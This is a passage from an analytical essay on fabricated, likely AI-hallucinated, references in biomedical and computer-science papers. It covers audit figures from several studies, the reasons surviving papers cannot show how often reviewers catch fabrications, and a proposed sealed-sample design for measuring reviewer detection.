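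Some of the invalid references did not come from AI. Each year before 2025, including the years before ChatGPT, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, probably because the copy-citation button on a conference website supplied it.

Without human checks, audits like these can badly overcount fabricated citations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 939 references that software had failed to verify in AI survey papers. It attributed 78.5% of these failures to problems in reading the text and 16.4% to broken links. Only 5.1% of the references appeared to cite works that don't exist.

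### Biomedical papers

In a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported an audit of almost 2.5 million biomedical papers. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no existing publication. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software compared each reference with the record for its PubMed identifier, a number that points to an entry in a medical database. If the two didn't match, the software filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the title. The software's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged as fabricated were not.

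About one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In total, 2,810 papers contained 4,046 fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives 4,406, but this looks like two swapped digits, since CIDRAP and Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) both give 4,046.

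The true total is probably much higher. As Practical Neurology notes, the team estimated precision but not how many fabrications the system missed. The team also left out the 28.5 million references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could find a fabrication only if a person or software had attached another paper's identifier to it. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggests that publishers' matching software often does this.

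Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers by the time of the audit in February 2026, according to Retraction Watch. Some of the papers were only weeks old, but the figure suggests that journals rarely find these errors on their own after publication. It is weak evidence about reviewers, who see papers before then. Publicity may prompt corrections, since 26 of the 100 references on GPTZero's list had been corrected within a few months.

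### Why survivors give no detection rate

All of these audits count fabricated citations that reviewers missed. A detection rate also requires the number that reviewers caught, which conferences and journals rarely publish. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of computational linguistics conferences, names limited access to reviews and rejected papers as an obstacle to a fuller analysis.

NeurIPS shows how little the survivors reveal. Let $N$ be the number of submissions with a fabricated reference, $a$ the share of papers that the conference would accept anyway, and $D$ the share of affected papers that reviewers catch and reject for that reason. The number of affected papers that survive is

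$$S = N a (1 - D)$$

The conference received 21,575 submissions and accepted 24.5% of them. If papers with fabricated references were otherwise as good as the rest, the 53 affected papers fit any of these cases:

| Affected papers that reviewers catch | Affected submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 216 | 1% |
| 50% | 432 | 2% |
| 90% | 2,161 | 10% |

The conference rejects about three quarters of all papers, so it would have rejected about that share of the affected submissions even if no reviewer had checked any references. We therefore can't count every rejected paper with fabricated citations as one that reviewers caught.

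Borrowing the missing number from another study can give absurd results. Stringhini and Blackburn report that the chairs of USENIX Security rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions (1.8%) in the first round for 2026 for citing papers that don't exist. Russinovich and colleagues found that about 5% of the papers the same conference accepted in 2025 had at least two likely fabricated references. The rates probably differ because the two groups used different definitions in different years. Treating them as rates before and after review would imply that peer review adds fabricated references.

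### Following references to publication

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, come closest to supplying the missing number. They audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where papers may not have been peer reviewed, and from PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. They looked for references with no matching publication and used regression to estimate each collection's hallucination rate, without judging whether individual papers were affected. Their conservative estimate for 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated references.

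Estimates of how many references are hallucinated depend heavily on the method. Zhao and colleagues estimate that between 0.11% and 0.24% are hallucinated for most PubMed Central journals. Topaz's team studied papers from the same archive, but their figures for late 2025 work out at about 0.013%, roughly a tenth as many.

Using data on papers that arXiv's moderators rejected as well as those they let through, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references passed moderation. If that estimate is right, the share that moderators actually caught could be anywhere from zero to 21.2%. Moderators reject papers for many reasons, and the study found that hallucinated references tend to occur alongside other signs of poor quality, so moderators could have stopped the other 21.2% by rejecting papers for their other faults, without noticing any fabricated references.

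The second estimate, 85.3%, concerns papers that appeared first on bioRxiv and later in a journal. The researchers traced 2,241 preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Treating the missing 14.7% as the reviewers' detection rate requires three assumptions:

- **Reviewers caused the removals.** Authors also cut references to save space, or find the mistake themselves. If 10% of sound references disappear between preprint and publication too, most of the 14.7% needs no other explanation.
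- **The unmatched references are fake.** A real paper that the databases don't list will usually stay in the bibliography, which makes fabrications seem more persistent than they are.
- **Journals didn't reject papers over fabricated references.** Preprints that never reached publication aren't in the sample. Suppose 100 preprints each have one fabricated reference, and journals reject 40 of them for it. If nine of the other 60 drop the reference, 85% of the published papers still have it, but journals have stopped 49 of the 100.

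The first two problems concern references that reviewers had nothing to do with. Comparing these references with sound ones from the same preprints would help with both problems. To address the third, researchers would need the journals' records of rejected papers.

arXiv has since become stricter. In May 2026, the chair of its computer science section announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI content, including hallucinated citations, as GPTZero reports. arXiv also uses a detection algorithm to identify suspect papers, according to CERN Courier. If fewer fabricated references now appear there, the reason could be that authors check more carefully or that arXiv catches more. The number of survivors can't separate the two.

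### Whether reviewers look

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers, 30 of whom answered questions about reviewing. Of these, 76.7% said they don't thoroughly check references, and 80% had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. With so few reviewers, the 95% interval for the first figure is wide, about 59% to 88%. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true share who don't check thoroughly may be higher.

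If each reviewer had a 23.3% chance of checking references thoroughly, a paper with three reviewers would have a 55% chance of getting at least one who did. That would be enough to catch many fabrications if thorough checks find fake references, but the survey didn't measure whether they do. Reviewers may also mean different things by "thoroughly."

### Compared with planted tests

These records have two advantages over planted citations. The flaws are real, so there is no risk that an editor made them too easy to catch. The reviewers were also doing their normal work, not taking a test that might have made them more careful.

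But the reviewers' job differed from a rater's. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, whereas a rater is asked for a verdict on every reference.

Real fabricated citations can still help a team design better planted ones. Ansari found false or borrowed identifiers in many of the 100 references, often alongside invented titles. A rater who follows a borrowed identifier may see a real paper and approve the citation without comparing the titles. While chairing a conference, Stringhini and Blackburn found a fabricated citation that named another chair as an author. It was so plausible that the chair had to check their own publication record.

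Searching for the title doesn't always expose a fabrication either. Stringhini and Blackburn found that some hallucinated references have Google Scholar entries because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found that such entries are becoming more common. A citation newly invented for a test has no entry, so raters may catch it more easily than a hallucinated one that papers have been citing for a year.

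Planted references copied from GPTZero's list would be realistic, but raters could find the list online. They may also be harder to catch than ordinary fabrications, because reviewers already missed them.

Conferences could measure how often reviewers catch fabricated references without planting any. Software would scan every submission before review, and people would confirm the fabricated references it found. For a random sample of the affected papers, the chairs would keep the results sealed until the reviews came in, then count how many reviewers had noticed. If 2% to 4% of submissions had a fabricated reference, the sealed sample would need to cover 2,500 to 5,000 submissions to include about 100 affected papers. That would be enough to estimate the share caught to within about ten percentage points. The chairs would also need to count how often reviewers wrongly challenged sound references.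 The result would cover only fabrications that the software could find, and some reviewers would spend time on papers that the chairs might otherwise have rejected at once.

None of this would measure how often raters catch citations that don't support the claims they are attached to. The Osei trial, for example, would pass every audit described here. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are the "tip of the iceberg." He considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations a bigger problem, and says researchers are far from even being able to detect them.
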